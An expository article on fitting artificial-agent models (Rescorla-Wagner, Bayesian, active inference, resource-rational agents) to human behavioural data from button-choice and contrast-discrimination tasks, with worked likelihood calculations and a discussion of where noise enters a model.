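# Linking artificial-agent models to human behavioural data

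## What it means to explain a person's choices with an artificial agent

Computational modelling of behaviour means writing down, as equations or a program, a process that could have produced someone's choices, and then checking it against the choices the person made. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it to study perception, learning and decision-making. Often the process is an artificial agent, a system that takes in observations, forms an internal state and selects actions. The agent can be much simpler than a language model, and some agents in this literature consist of two counters and a rule for comparing them.

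Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, asked 60 people to choose between two buttons 300 times each, in ten blocks of 30. Within a block, each button gave a point with a fixed probability, and the two probabilities added up to one, so if the right-hand button gave a point 75% of the time, the left-hand button did so 25% of the time. The participants did not know the probabilities, which the computer drew anew for every block. They began each block at chance, and by the tenth trial they pressed the better button about 85% of the time. They evidently learned, and the question is which learning rule produced their choices.

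*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes five candidate models for a task of this kind, and calls such models "algorithmic hypotheses" about behaviour. The first is random pressing, perhaps with a bias towards one button, which happens when participants stop concentrating. The second, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a press that was rewarded and switches after one that was not, apart from some random presses. The third, a Rescorla-Wagner learner, keeps an estimate of each option's value. After each outcome, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction (the learning rate) of the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual and expected reward. The fourth, a "choice kernel", tracks only how often the person has recently picked each option and tends to repeat frequent choices, whatever the rewards. The fifth combines the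 choice kernel with Rescorla-Wagner learning. Ostwald and colleagues add a Bayesian learner, which infers the reward probability from the whole record of the block.

These rules predict different choices on some trials. Suppose someone presses the right button five times, wins every time, and loses on the sixth press. Win-stay-lose-shift predicts a switch to the left. The Bayesian learner now puts the right button's payout probability at 0.75 and stays. The Rescorla-Wagner learner's choice depends on its learning rate. In the version that Ostwald and colleagues use, the estimate for the right button starts at 0.5. With a rate of 0.1, it rises to about 0.70 over the five wins and falls to 0.63 after the loss, so the learner stays. With a rate of 0.9, it rises almost to 1 and falls to 0.1, so the learner switches. A single trial like this proves little, because people make mistakes, but the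 differences over 300 trials may be enough to favour one rule for one person.

### Beliefs, values and policies

The Bayesian learner's belief state is its probability distribution over what it cannot observe directly, in this case the payout probability. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that the agent is aware. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent considers only two possibilities: either the right button is the good one and pays 75% of the time, or the left one is. Before the first press, it gives each possibility a probability of 50%.

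Bayes' rule governs how the belief changes. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed outcome under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. After a win on the right button,

P(right is good | win) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75.

A second win raises this to 0.90, and a loss then brings it back to 0.75. The learner in Ostwald and colleagues' task spreads its belief over every payout probability between 0 and 1, but it updates by the same rule.

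To choose a button, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers for how much it wants each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a point has utility 1 and no point has utility 0. An agent that is 90% sure the right button is good then assigns it an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, against 0.30 for the left. If pressing right also took away half a point, an agent with the same belief would prefer the left button, by 0.30 to 0.20. Choices therefore depend on beliefs and values together, and someone who observes only the choices can't see either one separately.

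A policy is the rule that maps what the agent knows to what it decides. "Press the button with the higher expected utility" is a policy, and so is win-stay-lose-shift, which doesn't use beliefs about payout probabilities. Ostwald and colleagues build their policies from three functions, which form a belief, turn it into values, and pick the highest value. They do not require the resulting policy to be optimal, and they point out that a sufficiently free choice of cost function will make any policy optimal. It is therefore easy to find some goal for which a person's behaviour is optimal, and doing so need not explain the behaviour.

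The standard formal model of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the hidden states of the world, the available actions, the possible observations and the rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states and of making each observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* gives the example of choosing a therapy when the patient's underlying condition is unknown. In principle this decision requires the patient's entire history, but the belief state summarises that history completely, so the decision-maker needs to keep only the belief state.

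The button task is a very simple POMDP because its hidden state stays fixed for a whole block. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* studies a related task in which two ports deliver rewards and the better port can change. The paper splits the problem into inferring which port is currently better and choosing an action given that belief.

The likelihood connects a model to data. It is the probability the model gives to the observed choices, as a function of its parameters. If an agent assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 to the four presses a person made, the likelihood of the sequence is their product, about 0.28. For a coin-flipping agent, it is about 0.06. Both numbers are probabilities of the choices given the agent, not probabilities that the agent is the right explanation. An agent that always takes the option it values most needs some allowance for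 slips, because a single unexpected press would otherwise make the likelihood zero.

### Where the ingredients come from

Probabilistic inference determines how confident an agent should be in its beliefs after seeing the evidence, given its starting assumptions, but not what the agent should then do.

In *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics*, Harré (2021) sets out a classical result from decision theory, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, an observer can assign each gamble a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher number. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two gambles, that the preferences do not run in a circle, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse the person's preference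 between them.

The theorem does not show that people have those numbers in their heads. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Harré follows, uses the term "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a person picks one option over another because its utility is higher. In his view, the choices come first and the utilities are a way of recording them. People behave *as if* they were maximising something. This position is respectable in economics, where the aim is often to predict what people will buy, but it is too limited for a psychologist who wants to know how the choice came about.

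People also systematically violate the axioms. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built an influential research programme on showing this, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Expected utility is therefore best treated as one component that an agent might contain, to be kept or dropped depending on how well the agent fits people's choices.

Computational neuroscience supplies hypotheses about mechanism. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, developed in the early 1970s from work on animal conditioning, explains why an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light. Under the rule, animals learn from prediction errors, and the light already predicts the food. Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, reviews recordings from behaving animals and human brain imaging that link the neuromodulator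 dopamine to a reward prediction error. Strictly, the match is with temporal-difference learning, a descendant of the rule that also counts the future rewards that the present situation predicts. Niv argues for studying the brain because different learning processes can lead to similar choices, so neural evidence can favour one model when several fit the behaviour.

### Two meanings of "agentic AI", and two ways to score an agent

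Ostwald and colleagues define an agent as any computational system that perceives its environment through inputs, selects actions according to an internal policy and acts to achieve specified objectives. A chess program meets this definition, and so does the Bayesian learner, which only has to store two counts per block. The definition is much broader than what most people now understand by "agentic AI", which is a large language model that plans, uses software tools and works through a task in many steps, and none of the agents that Ostwald and colleagues fit is a language model.

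The difference is practical as well as verbal. A Rescorla-Wagner learner has a learning rate, and a reader can say what it would mean for one person to have a higher rate than another. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of connection weights, and as Ku and colleagues observe, even its makers do not understand how it works. From here on, "agent" has the broad meaning, and "language-model agent" means a large language model that makes sequential choices, with or without tools.

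Engineers and behavioural scientists also judge agents differently. An engineer would count the points an agent earned in the button task, while a behavioural scientist asks how well it accounts for what people did, including their mistakes. On average, participants pressed the better button on 81% of trials. About five of them seem to have favoured the worse button early in the blocks. They lost points by doing this and gained no extra information, because the two probabilities sum to one, which makes a press on either button equally informative. An engineer would remove this behaviour as a defect, but a behavioural scientist would see it as something the Bayesian learner fails to predict and a reason to look for a better agent.

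The agent that performs best can still be the one that best fits people's choices, though this is not guaranteed. Slips aside, the Bayesian learner maximises reward on this task, and it also fit 44 of the 60 participants best on a score that penalises extra parameters. The Rescorla-Wagner learner fit the other 16 better. The only other agent tested was random pressing, and a comparison can rank only the agents it includes. Wilson and Collins therefore advise putting as much effort into the rival models as into the favourite or, better, having no favourite.

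Optimal agents are useful even when they fit people's choices badly. Niv distinguishes descriptive models, which capture behaviour as it is, from normative models, which specify how people should behave to achieve some goal optimally. Where people depart from the normative model, the gap may reflect limits on what their brains can compute, or a goal different from the one the researcher assumed.

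### Marr's three levels

Suppose the Bayesian learner fits someone very well. Whether we can conclude that this person applies Bayes' rule depends on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in his 1982 book *Vision* between three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register. The right-hand column below applies the same three levels to the two buttons.

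| Level | Question | Cash register | Button task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Adding prices, in any order | Earning points when the payout probability is unknown |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps approximate that solution? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Counting outcomes, or nudging a running estimate |
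| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Metal wheels or electronic circuits | Neurons, perhaps with dopamine as an error signal |

Bayes' rule can be a computational description, which gives the ideal solution to a problem, or a claim about the steps a person goes through to solve it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two. A mechanism that never represents a probability might still produce behaviour that agrees with the rule by approximating the right answers, much as an artificial neural network does. They still think the computational description is useful, because knowing which ideal solution a system approximates helps to explain why it behaves as it does, even when the steps inside are quite different.

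Ostwald and colleagues describe their agents as algorithmic-level theories, the more ambitious reading, but their own mathematics gives reason for caution. They prove that the Bayesian learner makes exactly the same decisions as a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose learning rate shrinks from one third to one quarter to one fifth, and so on through the block. One learner keeps a tally and the other adjusts an estimate, but people's choices in this task can't show which procedure they use, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The data from the 44 participants are therefore decent evidence about which quantity people track in this task, but much weaker evidence about how they track it.

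Claims that an AI system resembles a person need the same care. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for the probabilities of logically related events, its answers broke the rules of probability in a systematic pattern like the one in human judgements. This is a similarity in output, measured against the same rules. But GPT-4 was shaped by a different problem than people were, since its main training task was to predict the next piece of text. This training seems to affect its answers even on simple tasks. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how far a match in behaviour requires a match in mechanism.

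Evidence about the lower levels has to come from sources other than a list of choices. In people, researchers study the algorithm through reaction times, patterns of error and similarity judgements, and the implementation through recordings of neural activity. In artificial networks, they can also alter an internal representation and see how the output changes, which is seldom practical in people.

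## Writing down the task, the agent and the measurement

Before comparing agents, a researcher has to write down what the experiment does, what the agent does in response, and how the agent's decision becomes a recorded key press. Ostwald and colleagues call these the task model, the agent model and the data model. Nearly all computational models of behaviour contain all three, but authors often don't separate them. Readers then can't easily tell whether an effect comes from the experiment, the assumed mental process or leftover error.

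The division is easy to see in their other experiment, in which 59 people completed 300 trials each. On each trial, they saw two striped patches, one on each side of the screen, and pressed a key for the side with the higher contrast. A correct press earned a point, and on average people were right 82.7% of the time. In the task model, each side is equally likely to have the higher contrast, the difference in contrast is uniformly distributed between zero and a maximum, and a correct press earns one point. This nearly describes the program that ran the experiment, and Ostwald and colleagues would ideally use the same code for both. That code can then show the task to a person, simulate data by having an artificial agent play it, or compute the probability of each press a person made.

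The agent model is the hypothesis about the person. It normally includes some knowledge of the task, so the instructions to participants matter. The Bayesian learner in the button task, for example, begins each block knowing that the two payout probabilities add up to one. If participants don't know this, they and the agent are solving different problems, and a poor fit may reflect the instructions rather than how people learn. Ostwald and colleagues recommend telling participants what the agent knows, such as that a button pays out only some of the time, but not what it has to learn.

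The data model describes the last step, from the agent's decision to the recorded key press. In both experiments it has one parameter, the post-decision noise τ, which is the probability that the recorded press differs from the decision. At τ = 0 every press matches the decision, and at τ = 0.5 the presses carry no information about the decisions.

### From the screen to the key press

Suppose the right-hand patch has the higher contrast, by 0.1 of the maximum difference. The agent receives only an observation, which is the true difference plus a constant sensory bias and a random disturbance that changes from trial to trial. If the bias is zero and the disturbance on this trial is −0.15, the observation is −0.05, which slightly favours the left. If disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent's belief state is about 60% for left and 40% for right. The agent gives a decision value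 of 1 to any side with a belief of at least 50% and 0 to the other, then picks the side with the higher value, which here is left. With probability 1 − τ, the recorded press is also left, which is incorrect. With probability τ, the recorded press is on the right, and the person earns a point even though the agent decided on left.

The same chain applies to the button task. The agent observes its previous press and the outcome without error, carries its belief over from one trial to the next, and uses the expected payouts of the two buttons as its decision values.

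The agent and the experimenter see different parts of this chain:

| Variable | Agent | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side, or payout probability | Has to infer it | Observes it |
| Contrast difference | Receives only a noisy version | Observes it |
| Sensory observation in the contrast task | Observes it | Has to infer it |
| Belief state, decision values, decision | Observes them | Has to infer them |
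| Recorded press and points earned | Observes them | Observes them |

"Observes" means only that the variable is available to the agent's calculations.

Some hidden variables are easier to reconstruct than others. The learners in the button task are deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same decision. Once the experimenter assumes a learning rate, the recorded presses and outcomes determine the agent's estimate on every trial. The agent in the contrast task is stochastic because each observation contains a new random disturbance that nobody records, so the experimenter has to average over all the observations the agent could have made.

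Modelling the task and the agent separately also allows the agent to be wrong about the task. In one version of the contrast agent, a sensory bias shifts every observation to one side, but the agent calculates its beliefs as if the observations were unbiased. A single model of both task and agent would have no obvious place for this mistake.

### The earlier split into perceptual and response models

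*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) splits the model in two, because an experimenter who studies decisions is making inferences about someone else's inferences. The perceptual model consists of the person's prior beliefs about hidden causes in the world and their assumptions about how those causes produce what they sense. The response model covers the path from the stimulus to the measured response. It contains the perceptual model, because the experimenter can't predict the response without first working out what the person believes. For decisions, the response model also needs a loss function, which measures how bad each action is in each state of the world.

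The response can be something other than a choice. Daunizeau and colleagues allow for reaction times and brain recordings, and *The Relationship Between Environmental Statistics and Predictive Gaze Behaviour* applies the framework to eye movements. In that study, the input is where a ball appeared on each trial, and the response is where the person looked.

Ostwald and colleagues match the perceptual model to the link between task and agent, and the response model to the link between agent and data. The match is loose, I think mainly because the perceptual model describes what the person believes about the world, whereas the task model describes how the experiment actually works.

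Daunizeau and colleagues also assume more about people. In their framework, everyone updates beliefs by Bayesian inference, at least approximately, and then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Someone who plays win-stay-lose-shift doesn't fit this scheme well, but Ostwald and colleagues can write that rule down as an agent. The older framework does include approximation methods for problems too complex to calculate exactly, though the two simple tasks don't need them. Daunizeau and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate beliefs from losses using choices alone, because any decision rule that is optimal under one combination of the two is also optimal under others. They therefore narrow the possibilities by placing prior distributions on the parameters.

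Compared with this, the three-part division is mostly a better way to keep track of the parts. It describes the experiment separately, distinguishes the decision from the recorded press, and leaves the choice of agent open.

### Choosing an agent

A Bayesian learner derives its beliefs from the structure of the task, so in the button task its only free parameter is τ. It can therefore easily fail to fit the data, which makes a good fit more informative. Some of the evidence for such agents comes from tasks in which uncertainty should affect the choice. In *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation*, an earlier study from Ostwald's group, Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues (2021) asked 24 people to choose repeatedly between a square and a triangle. One shape won a point 85% of the time and otherwise lost one, the other did the reverse, and the two swapped roles every 17 to 23 trials.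 One side of the screen showed the outcome of a choice, and the other side hid it. People chose the better shape 87% of the time when its outcome would be shown, but only 66% of the time when it would be hidden, so they evidently gave up some reward for information. The model comparison favoured an agent that keeps a belief state and adds a bonus for expected information to the value of each option.

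A Rescorla-Wagner learner needs much less knowledge of the task, and researchers can compare its learning rate between people. In *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning*, Usée, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people four patterns of circles that differed in the number of hidden coins and in the risk of an unpleasant electrical stimulus, which was 10% or 80%. After each of 40 trials, people reported which combination of coins and risk they thought the pattern had. A Rescorla-Wagner agent with an added bias in its initial expectations explained these reports better than agents that did not learn or that followed simple heuristics. The reports also let the researchers study learning separately from the decision whether to risk the stimulus. But the basic rule does not track how uncertain its estimates are, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer the side of the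 screen that shows the outcome in Horvath and colleagues' task.

Active inference builds the value of information into the agent's objective. The agent considers possible sequences of actions, which this literature calls policies, and favours those with low expected free energy. Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, write the expected free energy of a sequence π as

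G(π) = −E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)] − E[ln p(o | C)].

Here s stands for future states of the world, o for future observations, q for the agent's beliefs, and C for its preferences, expressed as a probability distribution over observations. E is the average over what the agent expects to happen. The first average is the information gain, or how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the state. The second is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. Both have a minus sign, so G is low when the agent expects much information, preferred observations, or some of each.

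The same quantity can take another form:

G(π) = E[H(p(o | s))] + D[q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C)].

The first term, ambiguity, is the uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the agent would observe even if it knew the state. The second, risk, measures how far the expected observations diverge from the preferred ones. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) define risk over states instead of observations and subtract "novelty" terms for what the agent expects to learn about the rules of its environment.

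Nehrer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a T-shaped maze. One arm gives a reward 95% of the time, and a cue at the foot of the T reveals which arm it is. Suppose an agent knows how the maze works but not which arm is better, and dislikes a loss as much as it likes a reward. Going straight to an arm then has the same pragmatic value as visiting the cue, where the agent neither wins nor loses. The cue removes all uncertainty about the better arm, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, while the outcome in an arm yields about 0.49. Visiting the cue therefore has the lower expected free energy, even for an agent that looks only one step ahead. An agent that cares only about reward would have to look two steps ahead to prefer the cue.

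Active inference is attractive because one objective covers both exploration and reward. People's willingness to pay for information in Horvath and colleagues' study fits this idea, but the agent that did well there was a Bayesian learner with an information bonus, so the result is not evidence for active inference in particular. In the button task, both presses are equally informative, so the information terms cancel, and an active inference agent with exact beliefs and a preference for points would rank the buttons just as the Bayesian learner does. Ostwald and colleagues reasonably ask whether tasks this simple need the approximate inference that active inference normally uses. Specifying the agent's preferences is another difficulty, and Torresan and colleagues complain that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how modellers should do it. In their simulated navigation task,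 agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about their environment, so the choice of preferences can matter a good deal.

Resource-rational analysis keeps the idea of optimality but takes into account the effort of thinking. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the procedure that Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2020. The researcher describes what a mental ability is for, sets out algorithms that could do the job, picks the one that best balances performance against the resources it uses, compares it with data, and repeats the process until satisfied. In the button task, shrinking the learning rate correctly requires a running count of trials. If counting takes effort, a constant rate could be the better choice overall despite earning slightly fewer points. This would justify the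 constant rate, which is otherwise just an assumption, but only if someone can measure the effort of counting independently. Ostwald and colleagues object that Lieder and Griffiths do not explain how to estimate such agents from data. This gap is more statistical than theoretical, and a researcher could fill it by adding a data model.

Chandramouli and colleagues' own approach, computational rationality, is closely related and suits more complicated behaviour. They place the agent in an external environment, which contains the task, and an internal one, which contains the limits of perception, memory, attention and the body. Together these form a POMDP, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward) finds a policy that does about as well as the limits allow. Their example is typing on a touchscreen. The simulated typist sees clearly only where it is looking, and has to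 choose whether to look at the keyboard, the text or the backspace key. It develops a proofreading habit during training, so the modeller does not write a rule for when to proofread. Such a model can also predict behaviour on a keyboard layout that nobody has used yet.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to learn a policy for each assumed memory capacity or level of motor noise before the researcher can compare it with a person. Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish this policy learning from fitting the person's parameters, even though software often does both together. The training can also go wrong. For instance, if the reward function penalises typing errors too heavily, the agent may learn to press no keys. A mismatch with human data might therefore come from a badly chosen reward or failed training, even if the theory of typing is right.

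*Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, which models how people learn reaching movements, argues that POMDP agents are easy to falsify. Optimisation determines the agent's strategy, so the theorist can't choose one to fit the data. This is an advantage if the theorist fixes the constraints in advance, but a smaller one if they keep revising the constraints until the model matches. That may be why Chandramouli and colleagues want modellers to state their goals and measures of success at the start.

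### Does active inference merge the world, the agent and the data?

Ostwald and colleagues criticise a 2022 tutorial on active inference by Smith, Friston and Whyte for using a single generative model to represent the environment, the agent's beliefs and its action policies. In their view, this blurs the difference between the world and the agent's picture of it. They add that the tutorial has no separate data model, and that it discusses fitting but never writes out the probability of a person's choices.

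Other active inference authors do draw these distinctions. Torresan and colleagues separate the "generative process", the actual environment, from the "generative model", the agent's version of it, which improves with experience. In Nehrer and colleagues' maze simulation, the better arm gives a reward 95% of the time, but the agent starts with no knowledge of the rewards. Nehrer and colleagues also distinguish the agent's *subjective* generative model of its environment from the researcher's *objective* generative model of the agent, and they connect this distinction to the "observing the observer" approach.

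The software has moved in the same direction. ActiveInference.jl, Nehrer and colleagues' package for the programming language Julia, estimates an agent's parameters from recorded behaviour. Version 1.0.0 of pymdp, a similar library for Python, should integrate more easily with statistical tools for fitting, according to its *Announcement*. pymdp's *Fitting the parameters of active inference agents performing in the T-Maze environment* loads the maze, the agent and the likelihood function as separate components, which is very close to the three-part division into task, agent and measurement.

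The criticism therefore applies to one way of presenting active inference, and the framework does not require the merger. The criticism was stronger on data analysis. Nehrer and colleagues themselves note that earlier packages did not usually let users fit models to observed behaviour, and that the 2022 tutorial's procedure worked only in Matlab and with one class of estimation methods. Their package, as they describe it, still has a smaller problem. The agent's last step produces a probability for each action, and the fit compares the recorded action directly with these probabilities. The model has no separate parameter for slips, so it treats pressing the wrong key by accident and wavering between two options as the same kind of randomness.

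### Where the randomness enters

People often choose differently in what looks like the same situation, so a model of their choices needs randomness. Modellers can put it in perception, in learning, in the choice between options or after the decision. Papers often leave its placement unexplained, although each placement is a different claim about the person.

Perceptual noise means that the person's senses are imprecise. In the contrast task, it causes many errors when the patches look similar and almost none when the difference is obvious. Post-decision noise means that the person decided one thing and did another, perhaps because their attention lapsed or their finger slipped. Its effect does not depend on how hard the trial is, so it shows most clearly in errors on the easiest trials.

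The most familiar option in models of learning is the softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(b)).

Q(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over all options, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the values affect choice. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and at high β the agent chooses the best option nearly every time. With β = 5 and two buttons valued at 0.55 and 0.45, the better one gets 62% of the presses. At 0.70 and 0.30 it gets 88%, and at 0.95 and 0.05 it gets 99%. With post-decision noise of τ = 0.12, it would get 88% in all three cases. Softmax therefore predicts that mistakes cluster early in a block, when the learner has little evidence and the values are close together, whereas τ spreads deviations from the agent's decisions evenly over the block.

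The two rules also differ when the values are equal. Softmax then gives each button a 50% probability. The learners that Ostwald and colleagues fit always break a tie in favour of the left button, so at τ = 0.1 they give a left press a 90% probability on the first trial of every block. If someone starts on the right in five of the ten blocks, those five presses out of 300 count as slips, even though none of them went against a preference. They alone would add almost 0.02 to τ, whose fitted values ranged from 0.02 to 0.22 among the people whom the Bayesian learner described best.

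Softmax can be interpreted psychologically in more than one way. It can describe a person who deliberately tries the less promising option now and then. Ostwald and colleagues would then put it inside a stochastic agent and use τ only for slips. Daunizeau and colleagues mention it as decision noise that scales with the expected loss, and place it in the response model. The formula and its predictions are the same under both interpretations, so a good fit can't show whether the person was exploring. Nehrer and colleagues use softmax twice, with one precision parameter for choosing among action sequences and another for choosing the next action.

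Noise in learning has a more lasting effect, because a disturbed estimate carries over to later trials. Suppose a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has an estimate of 0.63 for the right button, and noise lowers it to 0.48. The learner now presses left. If that press wins, the estimate falls to 0.43 and the learner presses left again. One disturbance has produced two unexpected presses in a row, whereas slips under τ occur independently. None of the learners that Ostwald and colleagues fit has this kind of noise. A model without it can only account for such runs as a series of slips or as a response to the outcomes, which can distort the fitted values of τ, the learning rate or both.

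The contrast task shows how large the distortion can be. A person with sensory noise of 0.2 and τ = 0.05 practically never misperceives the maximum contrast difference, but still presses the wrong key 5% of the time. A model without τ can reproduce those errors only with sensory noise of about 0.6. At a contrast difference of 0.2, that model would predict 63% correct presses, while the person manages 81%. The fitted value will be a compromise that makes the person's eyesight look worse than it is. Including both parameters helps but does not separate them perfectly. In Ostwald and colleagues' simulations, the estimate of sensory noise included a little of the post-decision noise when sensory noise was low, and the fits overestimated low to moderate values of τ when sensory noise was at its highest.

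The random part of a model can also account for behaviour that isn't random. Some participants seem to have favoured the worse button early on, and the Bayesian learner can fit them only with a higher τ, which applies to the whole block. If someone's first five presses in every block of 30 go against the agent's decision and the other 25 agree with it, the best-fitting τ is about 0.17. The model then predicts slips on about 17% of the later trials, where the person made none. Ostwald and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern across the group, where the fitted models chose the better button too often at the start and not often enough after the tenth trial.

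One remedy is to measure a source of noise separately. The reaching model in *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* uses motor noise measured in a different task, so the researchers can't adjust the noise afterwards to make up for a wrong account of how people learn.

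## Computing how probable the agent makes each observed choice

An agent's decisions are hidden, so researchers test it by its likelihood, the product of the probabilities it gives to the recorded presses. Over 300 trials this product becomes tiny. An agent that flips a coin gives any particular sequence a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. Researchers therefore add up the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives about −208 for the coin. This sum, the log-likelihood, can't exceed zero, and a higher value means a better fit. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) cites a convention that a difference of more than 5 to 10 points is strong evidence for one model over another.

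For the contrast agent, the probability of a press is an average over all the observations the agent could have made, weighted by their probability. This is called marginalising. Using only the most likely observation would give the wrong probability. For example, when the right-hand patch is stronger by 0.1 of the maximum difference and there is no sensory bias, the most likely observation is 0.1, so the agent would seem to decide on the right every time, even though noise pushes some observations below zero.

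### Using the person's own history

In the button task, each decision depends on what happened earlier in the block. The researcher therefore gives the agent the person's earlier presses and the outcomes the person saw, then computes the probability of the person's next press. Letting the agent play the block by itself and comparing its presses with the person's gives the wrong answer.

Suppose an agent picks one of two buttons at random at the start of a block and then sticks with it, and a person presses right 30 times. The agent produces this sequence half the time, so the likelihood is 0.5. Over many simulated runs in which the agent makes its own choices, it presses right in half the runs on every trial. Multiplying these shares across the 30 trials gives 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, which is also the likelihood for a coin. Multiplying them treats the presses as independent, like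 coin flips, but each of the agent's presses after the first depends on the one before.

The correct calculation follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence of presses is the probability of the first press, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Van Opheusden and colleagues add only the assumption that future stimuli do not affect present responses.

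For example, suppose someone presses right four times, winning on the first two presses and losing on the third. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with τ = 0.1 starts from a tie, which Ostwald and colleagues break in favour of the left, so the first press has a probability of 0.1. After each win the learner decides on the right, so the second and third presses each have a probability of 0.9. The probability of the fourth press depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the estimate for the right button is still 0.54 after the loss, so the probability is 0.9. With a rate of 0.9, the estimate drops to 0.10, so the probability is 0.1. The likelihood of all four presses is therefore 0.073 with the lower rate and 0.008 with the higher, which favours the lower rate by nine to one.

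The learner is deterministic, so computing the likelihood requires no averaging. The outcomes also have probabilities, but these depend on the button and its payout probability, not on the learning rate or τ. Including them would multiply the likelihood by the same number for every parameter setting, so researchers can leave them out when fitting the learner.

### The formula for the contrast task

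The contrast task is simpler in that no trial depends on the trials before it. Participants completed ten blocks of 30 trials, and after each press the points they had earned appeared for one second. The average contrast of the two patches was always the same, so when one became stronger the other became weaker. The instructions warned participants that the difference between the patches would sometimes be obvious and sometimes subtle.

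Let c be the contrast difference as a share of the maximum, positive when the right-hand patch has the higher contrast. The agent's observation comes from a normal distribution with mean c + η and standard deviation σ, where η is the sensory bias and σ the sensory noise. Ostwald and colleagues prove that the agent considers the right side more probable exactly when the observation is above zero. This holds because both sides are equally likely beforehand, the possible differences are the same on both sides, and the noise is equally likely to push the observation either way.

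The probability of deciding on the right is therefore the probability that the observation exceeds zero, which is Φ((c + η)/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A right press can come about in two ways: the agent decides on the right and the press matches, or it decides on the left and the press flips. Adding the two gives

P(right) = (1 − τ) Φ((c + η)/σ) + τ [1 − Φ((c + η)/σ)].

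With c = 0.1, η = 0, σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 and Φ(0.5) is 0.691, so

P(right) = 0.95 × 0.691 + 0.05 × 0.309 = 0.672.

This trial adds ln 0.672, or −0.40, to the log-likelihood if the person pressed right, and ln 0.328, or −1.11, if they pressed left.

The bias appears in the formula only because the agent doesn't know about it and so doesn't subtract η before deciding. The agent's confidence does not appear, because observations of 0.01 and 0.9 lead to the same decision. Presses in this task are therefore evidence about where the agent divides left from right, but not about how it calculates its belief.

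P(right) plotted against c forms an S-shaped curve that psychologists call the psychometric function. Each parameter changes the curve differently. The first row below is a baseline with σ = 0.2, η = 0 and τ = 0, and each remaining row changes one parameter.

| Parameters | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| More sensory noise, σ = 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
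| Bias to the right, η = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Post-decision noise, τ = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

More sensory noise flattens the curve. At σ = 0.1 it is almost a step, and at σ = 0.9 it is almost a straight line. A positive bias moves the curve to the left, so the agent is undecided at c = −η instead of zero. Post-decision noise compresses the curve into the range from τ to 1 − τ.

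Errors on obvious trials can strongly affect the fit. At σ = 0.2, with τ = 0 and no bias, the probability of pressing left when the right patch is stronger by the maximum difference is about three in ten million, and this error lowers the log-likelihood by 15 points. With τ = 0.05, the same error lowers it by 3 points. Without τ, a single accidental keypress could outweigh the evidence from dozens of ordinary trials.

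### Running the agent and counting

The other way to find P(right) is to run the agent many times. On each run, the researcher draws an observation and lets the agent decide, then uses the share of decisions for the right across all runs in place of Φ. Ostwald and colleagues call the result an "agentic" likelihood, as opposed to an analytical one. They think most current research with complex agents relies on it, often without discussing it.

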